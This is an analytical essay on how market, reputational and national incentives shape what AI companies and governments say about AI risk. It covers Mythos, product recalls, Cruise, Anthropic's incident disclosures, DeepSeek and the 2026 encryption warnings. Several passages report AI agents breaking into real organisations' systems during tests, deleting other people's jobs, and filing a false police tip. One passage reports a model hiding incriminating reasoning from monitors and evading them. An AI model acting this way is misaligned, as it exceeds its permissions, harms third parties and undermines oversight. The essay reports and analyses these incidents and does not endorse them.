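Mythos had a similar effect. A fund of security companies dropped about 4% when news of the model leaked in the spring, but soon recovered (TradingPedia's *UBS Flags Cybersecurity Pullback as Entry Point Despite AI Attack Fears* (2026)). After the official announcement, Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) linked a fall in software stocks on April 9 to Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. Palantir, ServiceNow and Intuit lost between 6% and 8% that day, according to Tech Newsday's *Software stocks fall as Anthropic unveils latest AI model* (2026). But Anthropic had made the announcement two days earlier, and share prices usually react to important news within minutes. Either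 investors needed time to digest the news or something else caused the fall.

#### What the event studies add

Journalists have to explain every large fall in share prices the same day, so they pick the day's most interesting news as the cause. An event study, like the one on dot-com name changes, at least accounts for how the shares would have moved otherwise.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines 31 companies around the COBOL episode. It finds that shares in eight firms that sell services for old computer systems fell about 6.4% over the three days centred on February 24, compared with a group of seven large software companies. Shares in sixteen banks, insurers and payment firms fell 2.6%. The second result is odd because a bank with old software should gain if replacing it gets cheaper.

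Almost all of the service firms' fall came on February 23. Measured from the 24th, the fall is only about 0.9%. The author focused on February 23 partly because it separated the groups most clearly, which makes the effect look stronger than a date chosen in advance would. The author calls the exercise exploratory, and its results should be read that way.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) avoids the problem by using many dates. It covers 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and ranks US companies by how closely their shares had followed AI use over the previous 13 weeks. Around the releases, shares in the most exposed companies did better than shares in the least exposed. So releases seem to be good news for companies that investors associate with AI, even if particular software firms suffer.

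Taboga compares share price movements after two Chinese AI releases and calls the results descriptive. Nvidia fell 17% in January 2025 after DeepSeek's R1 suggested that good models might need far fewer chips. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, rival Chinese laboratories had the worst losses, with Zhipu falling 35% and MiniMax 17%. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and the second also overlapped with a flare-up of the war between the United States and Iran.

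To test the accusation, a study would need to compare releases that came with a warning of danger to equally capable releases without one, and look at the share price of the company that gave the warning. None of these studies does that. This was impossible for Mythos because Anthropic's shares did not trade until November.

Anthropic's funding rounds give a rough indication of whether the Mythos warning made investors value each dollar of its sales more highly. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, records that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, before the warning, when its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. In May, after the warning, they valued it at $965 billion, when the rate was above $47 billion. The ratio of valuation to annual revenue therefore fell from about 27 to at most 20.5. If the warning pushed the ratio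 up, something else more than offset the effect, possibly growth itself, since these ratios tend to shrink as companies grow. The warning may still have helped to bring in the sales.

### The case for the accusation

The timing of the companies' warnings looks bad. In about two weeks around the start of June, Anthropic called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" in building the most powerful models, and Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed an international body that could slow such work down. In the same period, both companies filed for stock market listings. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, which it described as "Mythos-class", to the public and raised the weekly limits for subscribers to its coding tool by half. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* argues that a company gives up nothing by publishing a warning, while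 its launches and listings show what it is really committed to.

The class of model that was too dangerous for general release in April was on general release two months later. By October Anthropic had turned Glasswing from a restricted group into one tier of a programme through which security professionals could apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions. Two of the original partners, Amazon and Google, had also invested in Anthropic, and they got a head start on smaller software companies and on the independent researchers who earn bounties by finding flaws.

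Anthropic had said all along that it meant to sell such models widely once it had safeguards, and Fable 5 came with filters that passed risky security questions to a weaker model. Amazon and Google also run much of the software everyone else depends on, so any sensible list of defenders would include them. Outsiders can't judge whether two months was how long the safeguards took or how long the commercial side was willing to wait.

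### The case against it

Holding back a finished model delays sales, but it is unclear how much this cost Anthropic. Its revenue grew quickly that spring anyway, and a company short of computing power might not have been able to serve such an expensive model to millions of people. If computing power was the real constraint, the restriction cost Anthropic little.

Anthropic has risked business for its safety positions elsewhere. Early in 2026 the Trump administration wanted it to remove guardrails from its models. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon named it a supply chain risk (Freedman, in *Anthropic files for IPO*), a label that threatens a company's government business and makes its other customers nervous. A company that cared only about looking powerful would have taken the contract. But the dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, so it is weak evidence about whether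 Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of Mythos. Freedman adds that Amodei later went to the White House to discuss Mythos, so the warning may have helped to repair the relationship.

In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that its positions on safety could provoke a political backlash. This is some evidence against the view that those positions are meant to please investors, though lawyers also list unlikely risks in prospectuses.

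Events have mostly supported the warnings. British testers confirmed Mythos's main abilities within weeks, and by September OpenAI was reporting similar or greater abilities in its own model. While taking a hacking test during the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The charge of regulatory capture is weaker still on this evidence. Limits on the most powerful models would restrict OpenAI and Anthropic first and give the companies behind them time to catch up, though they might also preserve the two companies' lead. The details of their lobbying would reveal more about their motives than their speeches do. A developer that wants to burden small rivals should oppose exemptions for them, while one that is worried about catastrophe has little reason to care whether a start-up with a modest model has to comply.

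### Telling a sincere warning from a promotional one

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if it costs more than the publicity is worth. Suppose a warning and a two-month delay later bring a developer $300 million in extra sales. If the delay costs $200 million, a company that saw no danger would still issue the warning and delay. If it costs $500 million, only a company that feared an accident or had badly misjudged its market would do so. Nobody outside Anthropic knows either figure for Mythos.

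A sincere speaker should also make the warning easy to check. That is difficult with software flaws, because publishing the evidence would show attackers how to exploit them. For many of its findings, Anthropic instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The code changes if anyone alters a single letter of the document. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can use the hash to confirm that it existed on April 7. A company that had made up its discoveries would be foolish to do this. The hashes don't show how dangerous the flaws were, but they make part of the warning a verifiable disclosure.

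Whether a warning also advertises the product depends partly on its content. A warning that a model could break into a bank frightens the public but attracts the bank's security team, while a warning that the model sometimes hides what it is doing gives customers no reason to buy it. OpenAI published both kinds of statement about Astra. Its safety overview reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when told to try. Someone writing only to promote Astra would have left that out. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also made predictions that seem unlikely to attract customers. Axios reports that he wrote that the Hugging Face break-in was probably only the start, and that future agents would pay for their own computing power and answer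 only partly to humans.

Even so, many warnings will be both sincere and promotional. A warning about software flaws is useless unless the people who can fix them hear it, so an honest developer wants attention as much as a cynical one does. That attention may also spur on rivals, as in Ding's model. The researchers who found the flaws may have been frightened and their colleagues in sales delighted, but both groups could have approved the same announcement.

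Internal records could show which motive led Anthropic to limit access to Mythos. If the company had planned a general launch and cancelled it after seeing the security test results, the fear probably came first. If it had planned an exclusive launch for large customers before running those tests, Altman's joke was closer to the truth.

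## How the need for customers' trust leads companies to understate harm

A bank may welcome a model that can find weaknesses in its security, but not one that might leak its customers' records. Admitting a fault that could hurt customers doesn't help sell the product, so companies mostly gain by understating such faults.

### What recalls cost

Much of the evidence on what companies lose by admitting to customers that a product is faulty comes from recalls. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) examined how share prices moved after drug and car recalls. It estimated that a company's value fell by about twelve times the direct costs of the recall, such as repairing or destroying the faulty goods. Shareholders in rival companies lost money too.

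Suppose a fault costs $10 million to fix, and admitting it lowers the company's value by $120 million. If the company hides the fault and a journalist finds out, it loses $600 million. Hiding the fault then costs less on average than admitting it if the chance of exposure is below one in five.

But only part of the $120 million is a penalty for honesty. One faulty brake suggests that the factory may have made other mistakes, and investors are right to take that into account. Some of the loss would have happened anyway once the brakes failed. Recall studies can't easily separate the cost of the fault from the cost of admitting it, because they cover only faults that somebody announced.

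The size of the effect is disputed. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of such losses. When Mattel recalled several Chinese-made toys amid heavy publicity in 2007, the economic consultancy NERA estimated that the effect on its market value was negligible. Managers who fear a twelvefold loss may therefore be hiding faults they could have admitted at little cost.

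The losses to rivals also matter because they discourage companies from exposing each other's faults. If a recall only sent a carmaker's customers to its competitors, those competitors would gain by finding and publicising its faults. They lose that incentive if customers conclude that the whole industry is unsafe. Suppose four AI developers use similar safety filters, and a developer that admits its filter has failed loses $60 million and costs each of the others $20 million. If all four admit failures, each loses $120 million. If none does, they lose nothing until an accident exposes the failures. No developer gains when another admits a failure, and even one with a perfect filter loses $20 million each time.

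### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath. The vehicle then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The federal prosecutors' announcement, U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, sets out what Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator:

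- On the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to NHTSA in a video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing.
- That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that was supposed to cover events before, during and after the crash. The report left out the dragging.
- The same day, Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video. It did not correct the written report, and a further report ten days after the crash didn't correct the omission either.

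Cruise told journalists less than it told the regulator. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the company had shown reporters a video that ended before its car dragged a pedestrian. Even after Cruise staff learned of the dragging, they kept giving the press an account that left it out.

In a November 2024 agreement, Cruise admitted to providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. A company has strong reasons to sign such an agreement even if it might have won at trial, and Cruise had handed over the full video, which would be odd if it meant to hide the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. But staff who knew about the dragging had ten days to add a sentence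 about it to the report, and a failed video link can't explain why they didn't.

Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). These fines were small compared with the damage to its business. California suspended Cruise's licence to operate driverless cars, the company's leaders left, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024, describes the early fallout). GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them.

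Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging was only part of the cause. The dragging itself was a serious software failure, and GM said the business would need too much more time and money. But the collision began with someone else's bad driving, and Cruise could have said so while also disclosing the dragging. By leaving the dragging out, it gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else it told them.

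### Slow to notice and slow to tell

AI developers disclosed many of their own faults in 2026, and Anthropic's are among the best documented. A company that discloses a fault late may not have known about it earlier, so a late disclosure is evidence of understating harm only if the company knew and kept quiet.

#### The filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, separate programs meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In its August risk report, it disclosed that the classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use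 had switched off blocking and logging, so Anthropic's usual reviews did not include this traffic.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them poorly, and Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got hired. It later used a Claude model to check everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They also read 30 of the deliberate tests, but they would have missed anything the model failed to flag.

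In February, while the filters were off, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low". It changed that rating to "low" in August. Anthropic says it hadn't considered the contractor platforms when it wrote the February report. If that is true, the first rating was an honest error.

The wait from April to August is harder to assess. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and searching 133 million exchanges takes time. But during those months the company raised money from investors and filed for its stock market listing. Anyone deciding that spring whether to trust its safeguards would have wanted to know about the gap, and Anthropic could have disclosed it before finishing the investigation.

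#### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks for itself on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, where the model filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

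The tip was marked as spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)), and published a report two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Most of the delay was in detection. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, Anthropic knew about it for less than three weeks before disclosing it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as "minimal". That description was fair, though the impact was minimal partly because of a spam filter.

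#### Who prompted the search

Claude models had also broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that Anthropic believed were cut off from the internet. Two of the first three organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and published its findings a week later.

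*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts by a quick method because it wanted to disclose soon, and that the search missed some tests that had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Waiting for the complete search would have made its disclosure more accurate, but the people affected would have learned of the break-ins weeks later.

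| Incident | How long it went unnoticed | From discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Biological filter off | Up to 11 months | About 4 months, if Anthropic found the gap when it closed it |
| First three break-ins | Up to 3 months | About a week |
| Fourth break-in | About 7 months | Less than 6 weeks |
| False police tip | More than 2 months | Less than 3 weeks |

Apart from the filter gap, Anthropic disclosed these faults much faster than it found them, which is reassuring about its honesty but rather alarming about its monitoring. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. An outside tip also led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, and the fourth break-in came to light only because METR was about to receive the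 transcripts.

Companies can also benefit from detecting faults slowly. Logging everything costs money, and, as in Dye's model, a company that doesn't look for faults has no bad news to hide. There is no sign that Anthropic switched off its logs for this reason. But if the public punishes companies for the faults they report and ignores the ones they never look for, careful companies will have the worst reputations.

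Anthropic also published an unusual criticism of its own August report. It gave a Claude model access to internal messages and documents and asked whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the model's review described the draft as largely faithful but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had blacked out an important incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have addressed some of them more fully with more time. Leaving the section unchanged looks like understatement, but printing the objection alongside it offset much of the effect for people who read that far.

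### What ordinary users are told

Few customers read risk reports. They learn about a product mostly from its advertising and from using it, and both can mislead them. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it quietly downgraded some requests that its safeguards flagged as risky. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company agreed to tell users when this happened after two days of criticism. Anthropic may have had a security reason for the silence, since a notice shows attackers which questions trigger the filter. But the silence also left honest users thinking that a poor answer was the best the new model could do.

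The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. In September 2024 it announced a group of cases about AI, including one against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

That November, the FTC brought a case against Evolv, which had sold AI scanners to schools and claimed they would detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The FTC alleged that one scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC can call a claim deceptive even if the company believed it, so these cases are better evidence that customers were misled than that anyone meant to mislead them.

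Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI knew its product was dangerous to children and marketed it to them anyway. A federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case in May 2025. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide what they knew about the danger to her son.

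In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing effective about it. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November.

A program may record hundreds of such warnings that no employee reads, in which case the people who approved the company's safety claims did not know about that particular boy. They could still have known how many users were in similar danger. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the estimate without pressure from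 competitors, though it did so only after the Raines had sued.

### Whether candour pays

Reassurance doesn't seem to have made people trust AI. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the countries with earlier figures, trust had fallen since 2022, while use had grown. Trust might have fallen further without the companies' reassurances, and the survey predates the incidents of 2026. But if so many people use products they distrust, a chatbot company that admits a fault may lose fewer customers than it fears. A hospital choosing software for its patients would probably be less forgiving.

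Investors have noticed the distrust. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic would list public hostility as a key risk in its prospectus, which was not yet public at the time. SpaceX had warned in its own prospectus that nonconsensual sexual images generated by its Grok model might cause "reputational damage" and a backlash from users or advertisers.

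There is some evidence that prompt admissions are expensive. Chen, Ganesan and Liu found in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (2009) that share prices fell further when companies recalled products proactively than when they waited. Investors probably took the haste as a sign of a severe problem. A company that routinely admits faults early might escape this, because investors could no longer infer from its haste how severe a particular fault was.

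Customers benefit when companies fix the problems they admit. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert studied 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer later injuries and recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. Shareholders may eventually benefit too, but a study of only the days around an announcement would not measure that benefit.

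Admitting mistakes can also improve a company's standing with readers who already expected them. Anthropic disclosed the filter gap in its August report, along with several other embarrassing failures, including an unmonitored AI agent that deleted other people's computing jobs. Mowshowitz thought slightly better of the company after reading it, because he had assumed that things were at least that bad and had not expected Anthropic to admit all of it. His better opinion depended on the report not having left out the worst failures.

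## How national prestige and economic confidence shape what governments say

A government that admits a fault may lose votes, investment or standing abroad, much as a company may lose customers. A government can also gain from alarm, because frightened legislators approve spending and controls. Officials may slant a claim to make their country look stronger than its rivals, to make it look threatened by them, or to keep voters and markets calm. All three motives predate AI, and historians can compare what officials said in earlier cases with documents that have since become public.

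### Silence, alarm and reassurance before AI

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on April 26, 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearest town the next afternoon but told the wider public nothing until the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Even then, the state news agency gave the accident only a few sentences. Kyiv still held its May Day parade, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the accident on television until May 14.

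Some of this was confusion, since the plant's managers had at first told Moscow that the reactor was intact. But national pride also contributed. According to minutes of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, Gorbachev told his colleagues on April 29 that honesty was the best course. He also proposed telling the public that the plant had been undergoing planned maintenance, so that the accident wouldn't hurt the reputation of Soviet equipment. This was nearly true, since the operators had been shutting the reactor down for maintenance when it exploded, but it was misleading because the equipment was partly to blame. Soviet engineers already knew that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power. That August, Soviet delegates in Vienna described the accident in surprising detail but put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992, the International Atomic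 Energy Agency's advisers shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design.

American officials exaggerated Soviet strength. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians, including Senator John F. Kennedy, accused President Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap", although the United States was ahead the whole time. In September 1961, the agencies used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers.

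The analysts had little evidence, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, misled them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The disagreements among the American armed services are more suspicious than the size of the error. The Air Force, which stood to receive much of the money for bombers and missiles, repeatedly estimated more Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did from the same intelligence. Its officers may have believed their estimates, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of spy-plane photographs that he couldn't publish without revealing the flights.

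The British government's reassurances about BSE, or mad cow disease, turned out to be wrong. In February 1989 a scientific working party concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the conclusion far more often than the caveat, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

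Lord Phillips, a judge who led an inquiry into BSE, reported in 2000 that "the Government did not lie to the public about BSE". Officials had believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. Phillips still called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because the public felt betrayed on learning that BSE had probably spread to humans. Ministers who believed the risk was remote were not shading the truth by saying so, but they came closer to it when they left out their scientists' caveat and sounded more certain than the scientists were.

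### Forecasts that lean upward

Official optimism is easier to measure in economics, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. The economist Jeffrey Frankel did this for 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). On average, governments overestimated economic growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 points two years ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. They also overestimated their budget balances by 0.2% of national income one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

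Part of the over-optimism in these government forecasts was bad luck, because the sample includes the 2008 financial crisis, which most private forecasters also missed. But forecasts were even more optimistic in euro area countries, whose rules limited their deficits. A finance minister there could meet the limit on paper by forecasting more growth, and honest error doesn't easily explain why such a rule would make forecasts worse. Chile avoided the bias by having panels of independent experts supply the main assumptions.

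Governments make similar forecasts about AI. When the British government launched its plan for AI in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, far more than Britain has managed in most years since 2008. The IMF made the estimate, but the government chose to quote the top of the range. It is too early to check these forecasts the way Frankel did.

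### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of Nvidia chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek wrote in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history.

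DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. Many commentators took the $5.6 million to be the whole cost of R1 and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. On January 27 Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. It would have been fairer to compare the figure with the cost of training a single American model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which would make DeepSeek's model several times cheaper, not hundreds of times. Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls on chips, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. DeepSeek had no obvious need to mislead anyone once journalists had left out its caveat.

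The American and Chinese governments each described DeepSeek's R1 in a way that suited them. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and his adviser David Sacks said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chinese state media presented R1 as proof that American export controls could not hold the country back. These accounts are compatible, since a company can have excellent engineers and also learn from a competitor's answers. The chips DeepSeek used are consistent with either view of the controls, because Nvidia had designed them to comply with the first American limits and Washington had later banned their sale to China as well.

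The American accusation grew on September 8, 2026, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Chinese officials had reportedly already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. It is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. The central dispute is over how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

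If the American official is right, the United States still has the better researchers, and restricting access to its models will preserve its lead. American developers also benefit, because they can tell investors that their cheapest competitors depend on them. If distillation is only a standard technique, China can credit its own engineers and assure foreign customers that American restrictions won't stop its progress. Both governments may believe what they say. A good test would be to block the distillation, keep Chinese companies' access to chips unchanged, and see whether their models fell behind.

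### From safety to growth

Official language about AI risk changed quickly once governments began to compete for investment. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

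About 60 countries signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance had warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government, by contrast, objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, which is a complaint that the statement was too weak on risk.

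Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. He also said the change would help "unleash AI and grow the economy", and announced an agreement with Anthropic at the same time. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

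Ministers changed what they emphasised, and voters are entitled to elect governments that care more about growth. The change doesn't show that officials privately thought AI had become safer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which some of the same governments had commissioned, came out shortly before the Paris summit and described emerging evidence of additional risks. Much of the work also continued under the new names. The British institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and its 2026 report on Mythos was equally careful in describing the model's abilities and the limits of the tests.

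#### Can CAISI mark a rival's work?

CAISI's position is more awkward because it belongs to the department that enforces export controls and promotes American industry. Lutnick instructed it to assess foreign AI systems, including for "malign foreign influence", and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found three DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones, most of all in software engineering and cybersecurity. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick responded by calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

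Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests, so CAISI would have been foolish to invent the numbers. It had much more freedom in choosing what to test. It measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives but ran no matching test for the American government's. That is a reasonable choice for an agency advising American buyers, but a buyer in Brazil or Kenya might want both tests. CAISI's measurements can therefore be accurate even though its choice of tests and the secretary's interpretation of the results follow the department's interests.

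### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, American officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects computers today. They did not say which kinds. They urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) compares two statements from that day. The White House's cyber office, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued one jointly. The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects American secrets, issued the other alone, for the networks that carry classified and military information.

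The warning came at a confusing time, because two days earlier Anthropic had published research on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged that this research did not threaten anything in use. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on December 3 that the secret discovery was a different one. That evening NIST (2026), the American agency that writes civilian cryptography standards, published a short statement. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly acknowledged that the secret findings were theirs.

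| Speaker | Reassurance | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Three US agencies together | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Industry should upgrade quickly |
| NSA alone | None | "Significant threat"; sensitive networks should "immediately accelerate" |
| NCSC | "No immediate threat"; people "should not worry about their bank account security" | Existing deadlines "aren't optional" |
| NIST | Confident in its post-quantum standards | Organisations should "aggressively accelerate" |
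| Anthropic and OpenAI | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Their own switch moves from several years away to the first half of 2027 |

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two American statements.

#### Why both American statements can be true

Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt once they have the means, according to an NSA release quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The urgency of switching to post-quantum cryptography therefore depends on how long the messages must stay secret.

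Suppose attackers will be able to break today's encryption in ten years, and replacing it takes five. A bank login needs to stay secret for only a few minutes, so a bank that starts now has five years to spare. An embassy's cables may have to stay secret for 25 years. Every cable a foreign service intercepts before the embassy switches will become readable too early, so the embassy is already late. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule is that an organisation is in trouble if the time its secrets must last plus the time it needs to switch is longer than the time until someone can break the encryption.

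The wording also leaves room for a narrower threat. The three agencies denied a threat that was both immediate *and* widespread. An attack that only a rich state could afford, against a handful of targets, would be immediate without being widespread. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise ruled out an immediate threat "to the public", which doesn't cover a threat to an army. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and beyond the reach of criminals, which fits this reading.

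The timing also had an innocent reason. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so the NSA had a deadline to publicize anyway. An agency that wants reluctant officials to pay for new equipment also benefits from an alarming discovery a month beforehand.

#### What nobody outside could check

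Outsiders did not know which algorithms were affected, whether the attack needed a quantum computer, or how much computing power it took. Readers of NIST's statement could easily have missed that these details were unknown. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the confidence NIST expressed seems to concern Anthropic's published research and not the secret findings.

Fewer of the sources were independent than it seemed. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted American officials closely "on what to disclose and when". On December 2, eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Two of the eight had made the discoveries, but readers didn't learn that until three days later.

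The two companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. They say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody can confirm this without the dates. People who bought Anthropic's shares on November 19 also can't tell whether the company already knew about the weaknesses. Publishing the dates might help attackers, for instance by revealing which model found the weaknesses and how long it took. But the joint statement also did not include hashes like those Anthropic published in April for its findings about software flaws.

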